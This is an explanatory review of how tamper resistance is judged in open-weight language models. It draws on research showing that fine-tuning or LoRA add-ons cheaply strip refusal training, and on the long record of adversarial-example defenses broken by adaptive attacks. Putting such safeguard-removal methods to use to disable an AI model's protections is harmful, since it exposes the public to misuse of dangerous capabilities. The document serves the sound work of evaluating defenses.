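# Judging tamper-resistance claims for open-weight models: lessons from broken adversarial defenses

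## What does it mean to call an open-weight model tamper-resistant?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama family and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight language models. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers can only send in text and read the replies. Developers of both kinds of model train in safeguards, which are properties meant to prevent harmful use, such as refusing to help with a crime. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove these safeguards. Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the internal activations they produce as the model runs, so that its safeguards weaken. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard withstands a stated class of tampering at a stated budget while the model stays useful.

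How much this matters depends on what open models can do. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. By then, several developers of closed models had warned that their systems were nearing thresholds for serious misuse.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which piece of text the model produces next. Training adjusts them in many small steps. In each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error (the "loss") and computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is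 the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Researchers often state an attacker's budget as a number of such steps.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. For a chat model, the data are usually requests paired with the desired replies, and each training step makes those replies more probable. Companies use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to tasks such as customer service. The process works the same way whether the desired replies are refund notices or instructions for fraud.

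Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Where a layer computes $Wx$ from its input $x$, LoRA computes $Wx + BAx$ and trains only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ of rank 8 together hold about 66,000. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. People can also share the added matrices as a small file, separate from the model.

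### Two kinds of safeguard

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, either by fine-tuning it on examples of good conduct or by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. The model usually still has the knowledge needed to answer them. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, likens safety fine-tuning to putting a smiling face on a model whose harmful capabilities remain latent and can resurface when the model is modified.

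The alternative is a model that lacks the knowledge. A developer can try to remove it from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, or keep it out from the start by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text and reported that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

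Much of a closed model's safety comes from protections outside the model. Its developer can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut people off. None of this carries over once the weights are public, because users who run the model on their own machines can leave out the filter, and the developer can't see what they do. The developer also can't withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over three million times a month. Any protection an open-weight model offers against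 its own user therefore has to be built into the weights.

### Early evidence that refusals come off easily

Two papers from October 2023 showed how little protection that was. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then posed 330 different harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5, counting the share that got the worst grade. Ten examples were enough to take OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, ten examples took the share from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred took it to 80%. The ten-example attack on Llama needed five training steps. Developers had spent thousands or millions of examples on the safety training that it undid. (GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, which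 the researchers altered through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so the weakness is not peculiar to open weights.)

The same team also fine-tuned on harmless data. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of worst-grade replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another harmless dataset, gave somewhat smaller increases. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for caution, but they didn't settle on either explanation.

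Size did not protect Llama 2-Chat 70B, the most capable open-weight model at its release, from losing its safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the model on one graphics processor with a budget under $200. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered version refused 5. Refusal counts do not measure the quality of the answers, so the researchers also ran MMLU, a general knowledge test. The score went from 0.62 to 0.63, so the test detected no loss of capability.

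Costs then fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for under $0.50 and from the 70-billion-parameter version for under $2.50, both in less than an hour. The changes fit in an add-on file of under 100 megabytes, so once one person has made it, others can download it and attach it to their own copies of the model.

### Four claims under one name

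A developer who calls a model tamper-resistant could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may be of little use in judging the others.

The weakest claim is that the safeguard survives ordinary customization. If a hospital or a school fine-tunes the model on its own harmless data, the model still refuses what it refused before. No adversary is involved, so the test is to fine-tune on the kind of data customers use and check whether the model still refuses. The Alpaca result is a failure of this kind. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this average-case safety problem from the worst-case security problem, in which the developer wants to stop any adversary.

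Against adversaries, a developer may claim only that the safeguard makes an attack harder, meaning that removing it takes more steps, data, money or failed attempts than the same attack would take on an undefended model. This claim can be true even when the safeguard offers little protection. Qi and colleagues point out that a defense might make attacks harder on average without any improvement in the worst case. An attacker is free to choose the easiest method. The safeguard also deters far less misuse if one person can remove it and share the result as an add-on file, because others then don't have to repeat the work.

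A stronger and more useful claim is that the safeguard withstands a stated attack budget. The developer names the methods, the data and the amount of effort, and claims that no attack within those limits succeeds. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 certificate means that a safe held out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. It doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. One successful attack within the stated limits refutes the developer's claim. The claim also covers only the listed attacks, so a safeguard that passed a test on harmful data alone might still erode when the model is fine-tuned on a hospital's harmless data.

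Finally, calling a model tamper-resistant could mean that nobody can remove the safeguard. Casper and colleagues argue that no model can meet this standard, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard. This seems right almost by definition, since an attacker with unlimited data and computing power could train the whole model again. In their view, a defense can at most make harmful fine-tuning hard enough.

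Everyday terms blur these distinctions. Even Qi and colleagues, who are careful about them, call a safeguard "durable" if tampering cannot remove it or if removing it takes significantly more effort. A reader who sees the word in a summary cannot tell which of the two the evidence supports.

### How researchers measure harm and ability

Researchers need a measure of harm to judge whether a safeguard survived an attack. For safeguards that keep a model ignorant of dangerous knowledge, they usually use the model's score on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of several thousand four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but safe enough to publish. Random guessing scores 25%, so a defender wants a score near 25% that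 stays there after an attack. The paper's own unlearning method lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Li, Pan and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, which is some evidence that scores on the public questions track dangerous knowledge.

WMDP accuracy is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. A low score is more informative, but it describes only the model's current state, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their unlearning method does not stop an open model from relearning the material. A model can also sometimes pick the right multiple-choice option from cues in the wording, so O'Brien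 and colleagues made versions of the biology test to limit such shortcuts. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues found cases where WMDP accuracy was uncorrelated with whether a model had unlearned certain kinds of weapons knowledge.

For refusal-based safeguards, the common measure is the StrongREJECT score, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The authors were reacting to inflated reports of success. One earlier paper had claimed that translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 in 43% of cases; when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their score therefore requires the answer to be useful as well as willing:

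$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. Otherwise, a language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1, and the score is the average of the two ratings. For example, an answer rated 0.75 and 0.5 scores 0.625. The model's grades differed from human grades by about 0.08 on average.

The score doesn't measure whether an answer gives anyone an ability they lacked. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose 313 questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. A high score shows that the refusals are gone, but it doesn't show that the model could help build a weapon. The researchers also say that 313 questions are too few for a definitive measure of robustness.

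Both harm measures need to be read alongside a test of general ability, because heavy tampering can leave a model that complies with every request but knows very little, and a heavy-handed defense can make a model safe by making it useless. Researchers check for both problems with tests such as MMLU (nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects), its successor MMLU-Pro, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation. In *TamperBench*, a standard set of tampering tests, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. Each of the 21 open-weight models in their study scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one such attack.

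A general benchmark can miss the loss of a specific skill. The unlearning method of Li and colleagues lowered its 7-billion-parameter model's overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. A medical student or a network administrator would want the model to keep that knowledge. An attacked model could likewise keep its MMLU-Pro score and lose the one skill the attacker needed.

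### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had been testing defenses against determined attackers for years before anyone tried to make language models tamper-resistant. Most of that work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and added a faint pattern, equal in strength to the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. People could see no difference, but GoogLeNet now labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts.

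Goodfellow and colleagues computed the pattern from the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeping the model's weights fixed. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights, with the data fixed. They then shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the loss. Each shift was negligible, but the effects added up across the image's many pixels.

Dozens of proposed defenses followed, and many that passed their authors' tests failed once someone designed an attack for that particular defense. Casper traces more than a decade of these broken defenses and connects them directly to language models. The old failures bear on how far to trust tests of tamper resistance, but they cannot settle whether a given safeguard works, because an attacker on an image classifier may make only a tiny change to the input, whereas someone with a model's weights may change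 anything. In both fields, the defender publishes first and the attacker studies the defense before attacking it. The evidence for a defense is mostly a list of attacks that did not work, usually compiled by the people who proposed the defense, and it is only as good as the effort they put into those attacks.

Tamper-resistance research already shows signs of the same gap. According to Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues found that researchers who propose defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in other researchers' tests the best defenses withstand several hundred.

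## Why did so many defenses against adversarial examples fail?

Most of the failed defenses blocked the standard attacks but left in place the weakness that those attacks exploited. The defenses' designers saw the attacks fail and concluded that the model was secure. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense, removed most of the protection.

The usual score for a defense is its accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed limit. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a common limit lets the attacker shift each color value by about 3% of its range, which people can hardly see. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is an easier test. Most of the defenses below were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights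 and how the defense works.

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed training one network, then using its output probabilities as the training labels for a second network of the same size. A handwritten 7 might get the label "80% seven, 20% one" instead of plain "seven". The softer labels were meant to make the second network less sensitive to small changes, and on one network the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95% to under 0.5%. The paper attributed the gain to a reduction in the attacker's gradients by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack behind the panda example.

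That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified version of the original attack fooled a distilled digit classifier on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so the paper concluded that distillation added no security.

The explanation lies in the last step of the classifier. The network gives each class a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

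$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Defensive distillation raises the temperature $T$ from its normal value of 1 during training, for example to 100, and returns it to 1 when the model is in use. Because training divides every logit by 100, the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large once the division stops. Carlini and Wagner found that the combined size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

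Suppose a model has two classes, with logits 200 and 0. The second class has probability $1/(1+e^{200})$, or about 10<sup>-87</sup>. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10<sup>-45</sup>, so the computer stores zero. An attacker who wants to raise $p_2$ by changing a pixel $x$ needs this gradient:

$$\frac{\partial p_2}{\partial x} = \frac{p_1 p_2}{T}\cdot\frac{\partial (z_2 - z_1)}{\partial x}$$

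With $p_2$ stored as zero, the gradient is zero for every pixel, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 turns them into 2 and 0. The probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, their product is about 0.1, and the gradient is no longer zero. The model's decisions do not change, because 2 is still larger than 0, so the attacker can compute the alteration on the rescaled model and use it against the original.

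In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks that worked from the logits and succeeded on 100% of images. They also retested the original evidence that raising the temperature strengthened the defense, and found that it had only disabled the old attack. That attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 0.5% at temperature 100, but with one of the new attacks, the size of the change needed to fool the model had almost no correlation with temperature (-0.05).

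Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled model without using its gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. When they made sufficiently strong examples on an ordinary network, these fooled the distilled one too. However, rescaling the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why.

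### Ten detectors

Researchers had little success making models classify adversarial examples correctly, so they tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten methods described in the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Some attackers in their tests did not know that a detector existed, and others knew everything about it. A third group knew the method but lacked the trained detector, so they built a substitute from similar data and attacked that.

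Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of weak attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. A fully informed attacker beat all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple images. A detector trained on adversarial digits caught 98.5% of the attacks from an unaware attacker, but an informed attacker beat it every time with changes only 10% larger.

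Another detector relied on a statistical difference between real and altered digits that had little to do with adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the MNIST images, where the pixels are almost always blank in real digits but were not in altered ones. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

The strongest of the ten methods, dropout randomization, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the defense worked. Instead, they found that their loss function suited gradient descent badly, replaced it, and reached 98% success. The attacker had to change photographs about five times as much as without the defense, though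 the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only method of the ten that was not completely broken.

### Gradient masking

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that results from how a defense is built. This masking took three forms.

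Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the model is not smooth or the calculation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the model unchanged to get its answer, but calculated the gradient as if a similar, smooth function had replaced the encoding. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough to reduce accuracy under attack from the reported 50% to 0%.

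Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. One team resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice did not reliably show how to attack the next. The team's strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over random choices.

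Gradients can vanish or explode when a defense chains together many computations, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. PixelDefend had this problem because it used a generative model to move each image, step by step, toward a more typical one before classification. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy and described computing gradients through the whole process as impractical. Athalye and colleagues again used a simpler function in the gradient calculation and reduced accuracy to 9%. They also showed that an attacker can sometimes avoid the long chain by searching over a different variable, such as the input to the generative model.

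They counted six of the seven defenses as completely circumvented, including PixelDefend at 9%, and one, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented. (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) slightly overstates this result by counting all seven as circumvented.) Defense-GAN replaces each digit with the closest image that a generative model can produce. An attack on an idealized version always succeeded, but it failed on the real program, which finds the closest image only approximately and so shifted the altered digits enough to undo the attack. A second attack, which substituted a simpler function in the gradient calculation as the attack on PixelDefend did, succeeded only 45% of the time.

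### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Researchers responded by testing their defenses harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and attacked each one substantially more successfully than the original paper had. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the original ones. The table gives the results for the six defenses whose accuracies are easiest to compare, all on CIFAR-10.

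| Defense | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training (generative version) | 55% | 37% |

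Some defenses failed much more completely than others. Mixup Inference added almost nothing, ending up about as robust as its underlying model was without the defense (42.5%). Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept a fair amount of real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues thought the paper did nearly everything right and at first expected the defense to withstand their attacks. The flaw was in the paper's own attack, which used part of its limited image changes to fool detectors that did not matter.

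### What went wrong in the tests

The crudest mistake was to test with attacks that ignored the defense. The Robust Sparse Fourier Transform compresses an image before classifying it. It was tested on adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier, and these stopped working once compressed. But an attacker who knows about the compression can include it in the gradient calculation. Tramèr and colleagues did so with little trouble, and typically had to change about 15 pixels per digit, the same as for an undefended model. The paper had claimed over 75% accuracy against changes to 55 pixels. This was implausible from the start, since other researchers had found that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit.

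Other teams attacked the right target but stopped too early. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to differ in how they rate the wrong answers, but its original evaluation ran the main attacks for only ten steps. Larger steps alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 of them cut it to 10%, and more steps made no further difference. Three attempts per image brought accuracy down to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to 0%. The original evaluation had used many attacks, but several were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

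Running an attack for more steps does not help if it optimizes the wrong loss. Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy trains a network to place each image near a target point for its class. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the largest logit was near 0 and the others near -200, which reminded them of distillation, an earlier defense. They tried the attack that had beaten distillation, dividing the logits by a large constant, but accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then minimized the distance to a wrong class's target point, since the classifier uses these distances to choose a class, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. If they had relied on the distillation attack, they would have greatly overestimated the defense's robustness.

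Coding errors can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found a bug that masked the gradients in the evaluation code for Sabre, a defense accepted at a leading security conference that year. Correcting one line reduced accuracy under attack to 0%. Sabre's developers revised the defense three times, and Carlini broke each new version by changing at most one line.

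Error Correcting Codes had a numerical fault of this kind. Its code applied operations that nearly cancel out mathematically but lose precision on a computer. The original paper contained a clear warning sign, because the model still had almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could shift every pixel by half its range. A shift that large can turn every image the same gray, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The paper cited the same accuracy curve as evidence that the defense was not masking gradients.

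Researchers can also credit a defense's robustness to the wrong part if they don't test each part separately. ME-Net discards a large fraction of an image's pixels at random, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. Tramèr and colleagues found that one version of the reconstruction step did very little, and its output was roughly the image with the pixels still missing. When they attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although an ordinary classifier would have dropped to about zero. Whatever robustness ME-Net had seems to have come from training on damaged images.

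Finally, averages can hide the worst case. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) points out that DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, rated each defense by its average result across attacks. If nine attacks always fail and a tenth always succeeds, the defense looks 90% robust on average, but a sensible attacker will use the tenth. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists estimating this worst case as one of the main reasons to study adversarial examples.

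Averaging over a model's randomness can mislead in the same way. The defense in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?* used random sampling, and it misclassified even unaltered digits about 5% to 10% of the time. That barely lowers its average accuracy. But if the model misclassifies an image 5% of the time, an attacker who can submit that image twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one error.

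### What survived

The main survivor was adversarial training, an idea that goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Madry and colleagues, in the version that became standard, look for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta; x+\delta, y)\right]$$

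where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $\epsilon$ the limit on that change. For each batch of images, the program first searches for the changes that raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the method of Madry and colleagues. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 3% limit, where several of the other defenses fell to zero. The only other paper among the nine from ICLR whose claims held up proposed a variant called cascade adversarial training. That paper claimed only 16% accuracy under a strong attack at about half that limit, where the Madry method kept over 70%.

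Adversarial training probably held up because it does not depend on making the attacker's search fail. Attackers can still use the model's gradients, and their attacks succeed on about half the images. The failed attacks on the other half are therefore better evidence of robustness than they would be if the model's gradients were zero. Madry and colleagues also trained against a strong multi-step attack and checked for the usual signs of gradient masking.

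Adversarial training protects a model only as well as the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. When k-Winners-Take-All, which deliberately scrambles gradients, was added to an adversarially trained model, accuracy under attack fell to almost zero. An adversarially trained model with ME-Net reached 32%, while the same architecture reaches over 40% without it. In these cases the added defense probably weakened the attack used during training, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks.

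Even the successful version has serious limits. It mostly protects against the kind of change used in training, it is hard to apply to large models, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. As of May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described it as robust in practice and listed the same drawbacks. Certified defenses, which come with proofs, have also survived, but the proofs typically cover only changes smaller than people can see.

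### Do the people who break defenses pick weak ones?

Nicholas Carlini wrote or co-wrote every study of broken defenses described here, so the record may reflect one small group's choice of easy targets. This objection is somewhat reasonable for single cases such as Sabre. Carlini saw signs of a flawed evaluation in the Sabre paper, and the failure of a defense chosen because it looked suspicious tells us little about defenses in general.

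The larger studies are harder to dismiss. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven detection papers to appear. Athalye and colleagues took every accepted paper at one conference that met their criteria, whether or not it looked weak. (One of the seven that failed in that study, a method for characterizing adversarial examples, was not meant as a defense, although its authors argued that it was hard to evade.) Tramèr and colleagues chose more freely, picking defenses that illustrated different ideas, and some looked vulnerable from the beginning. But they reported on every defense they had initially selected, and they skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as another. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defenses they tested confirmed that the results were accurate.

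Researchers who try to break a defense and fail may never publish the attempt, so the published record may make defenses look weaker than they are. The 2018 and 2020 studies also have the opposite bias, because they covered only defenses that had passed peer review at selective conferences, and the average unpublished defense is probably no better.

The best estimate of a failure rate is therefore the 2018 figure of seven in nine, though it comes from a small sample at a single conference. The 2020 result of thirteen out of thirteen is evidence that authors can run adaptive attacks on their own defense, pass peer review, and still greatly overestimate its strength, but it should not be read as a failure rate for all defenses. A defense that falls short of its claims can still offer some protection. Dropout randomization made attacks harder, and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept more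 than a third of its images safe, but neither was as strong as its authors had reported.

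## Which evaluation rules came out of those failures, and have they worked?

The rules that came out of these failures expose weak evaluations well, but researchers have kept publishing weak evaluations. Most of the rules go back to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which turned the record of broken defenses into a checklist in 2019. Its nine authors included Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, Carlini, who had broken it, and Madry, whose version of adversarial training had withstood attacks.

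### The 2019 checklist

A paper that proposes a defense should state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can test the claim fairly. An attacker with no limits can always win, for example by replacing the whole image, and a developer who never stated any limits can dismiss every successful attack as out of bounds. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the model. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

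Within those limits, the developers should try as hard as they can to break their own defense with attacks designed for it. Researchers tuned existing attacks on earlier defenses, so those attacks may fail against a new defense even if it is insecure, as happened with the Robust Sparse Fourier Transform. According to the 2019 paper, there is no justification for studying attackers who don't know that a defense exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers in their study of detectors only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and later regretted not making this explicit.

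Several rules check that the attack itself works. Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack succeed more often. If it does, the researchers stopped too early, as the Ensemble Diversity team did after ten steps. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks usually stop improving within 1,000 steps, although an attack on one defense needed a million. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step count is hard to justify as part of a threat model.

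Another check removes the limit on how much an attack can change an image. Any working attack should then succeed on every image, since it can turn each one into a picture of something else. The attack in the Error Correcting Codes paper failed this check.

Researchers should also compare attacks that use the model's gradients with attacks that only query the model. Gradient attacks have more information, so they should succeed more often. If they do worse, the defense is probably masking its gradients. This comparison is less useful for defenses that rely on randomness, because query-only attacks also tend to do badly against them.

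When researchers run several attacks, they should report the worst result for each image, not the average for each attack:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} f(a(x))$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $a(x)$ is image $x$ after attack $a$, and $f$ is 1 if the model classifies the result correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images. Its accuracy is 50% under each attack. The DEEPSEC platform reported average accuracy across attacks, which would also be 50% here. But an attacker who can try both attacks fools the model on every image, so the correct figure is 0%.

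Finally, developers should release their code and the exact model they tested. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the 2018 defenses than attacking them.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) warns readers not to follow its list mechanically. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, did not satisfy them all.

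### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that some teams that tried to follow the checklist still overestimated their defenses. Croce and Hein thought this happened because someone had to tune the attacks by hand for every new defense. Their alternative, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose. Two follow the gradient and shorten their steps automatically when progress stalls. A third looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

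One of the gradient attacks uses a loss that avoids the problem behind defensive distillation, where very large logits made the gradient vanish. Its basic form is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 2, 0 and -1 and the first class is correct, the loss is -2/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives -200/300, which is the same number, so inflating the logits no longer affects the attack.

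When one of the four attacks fails, another can succeed. One CIFAR-10 model had 89% accuracy under one of the gradient attacks and 0% under the other. On a k-Winners-Take-All model, the attack that looks for the smallest input change that causes an error did not reduce accuracy, but Square Attack cut it from 79% to 20%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, not counting those that use randomness. A version that needed slightly more computation brought accuracy below the reported figure for all but one model, and the standard version brought it more than 10 percentage points below for 13. Even the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' model fell from 47% to 44%. This was strong evidence that the original tests had been too weak, because AutoAttack was not adapted to any of these models and needed about as much computation as the original tests.

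*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the same approach into a public leaderboard. It fixed the datasets and the size of the allowed change, and its organizers ran AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They excluded models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimization while classifying, because no standard attack was reliable against these. They also built the checklist's gradient-free comparison into AutoAttack as an automatic warning, which appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy noticeably further than the gradient attacks did. They added the warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All model, which kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.4% when Square Attack was repeated more times.

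As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 had 73.7% accuracy under attack, up from 66.6% for the leader in early 2021. The newest papers on the list date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the same model first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that recent robust models have come closer to undefended ones in accuracy on unattacked images, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

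The second entry on the leaderboard shows why a fixed attack cannot replace an adaptive one. MeanSparse filters out small variations in a finished model's internal activations. When its developers added it to the top model, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.7% to 75.3%, which would have been a record. An attack adapted to the filter reduced accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below that of the same model without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with RobustBench's leading CIFAR-100 model and with another CIFAR-10 model, where accuracy rose one point under AutoAttack but fell two under the adapted attack.

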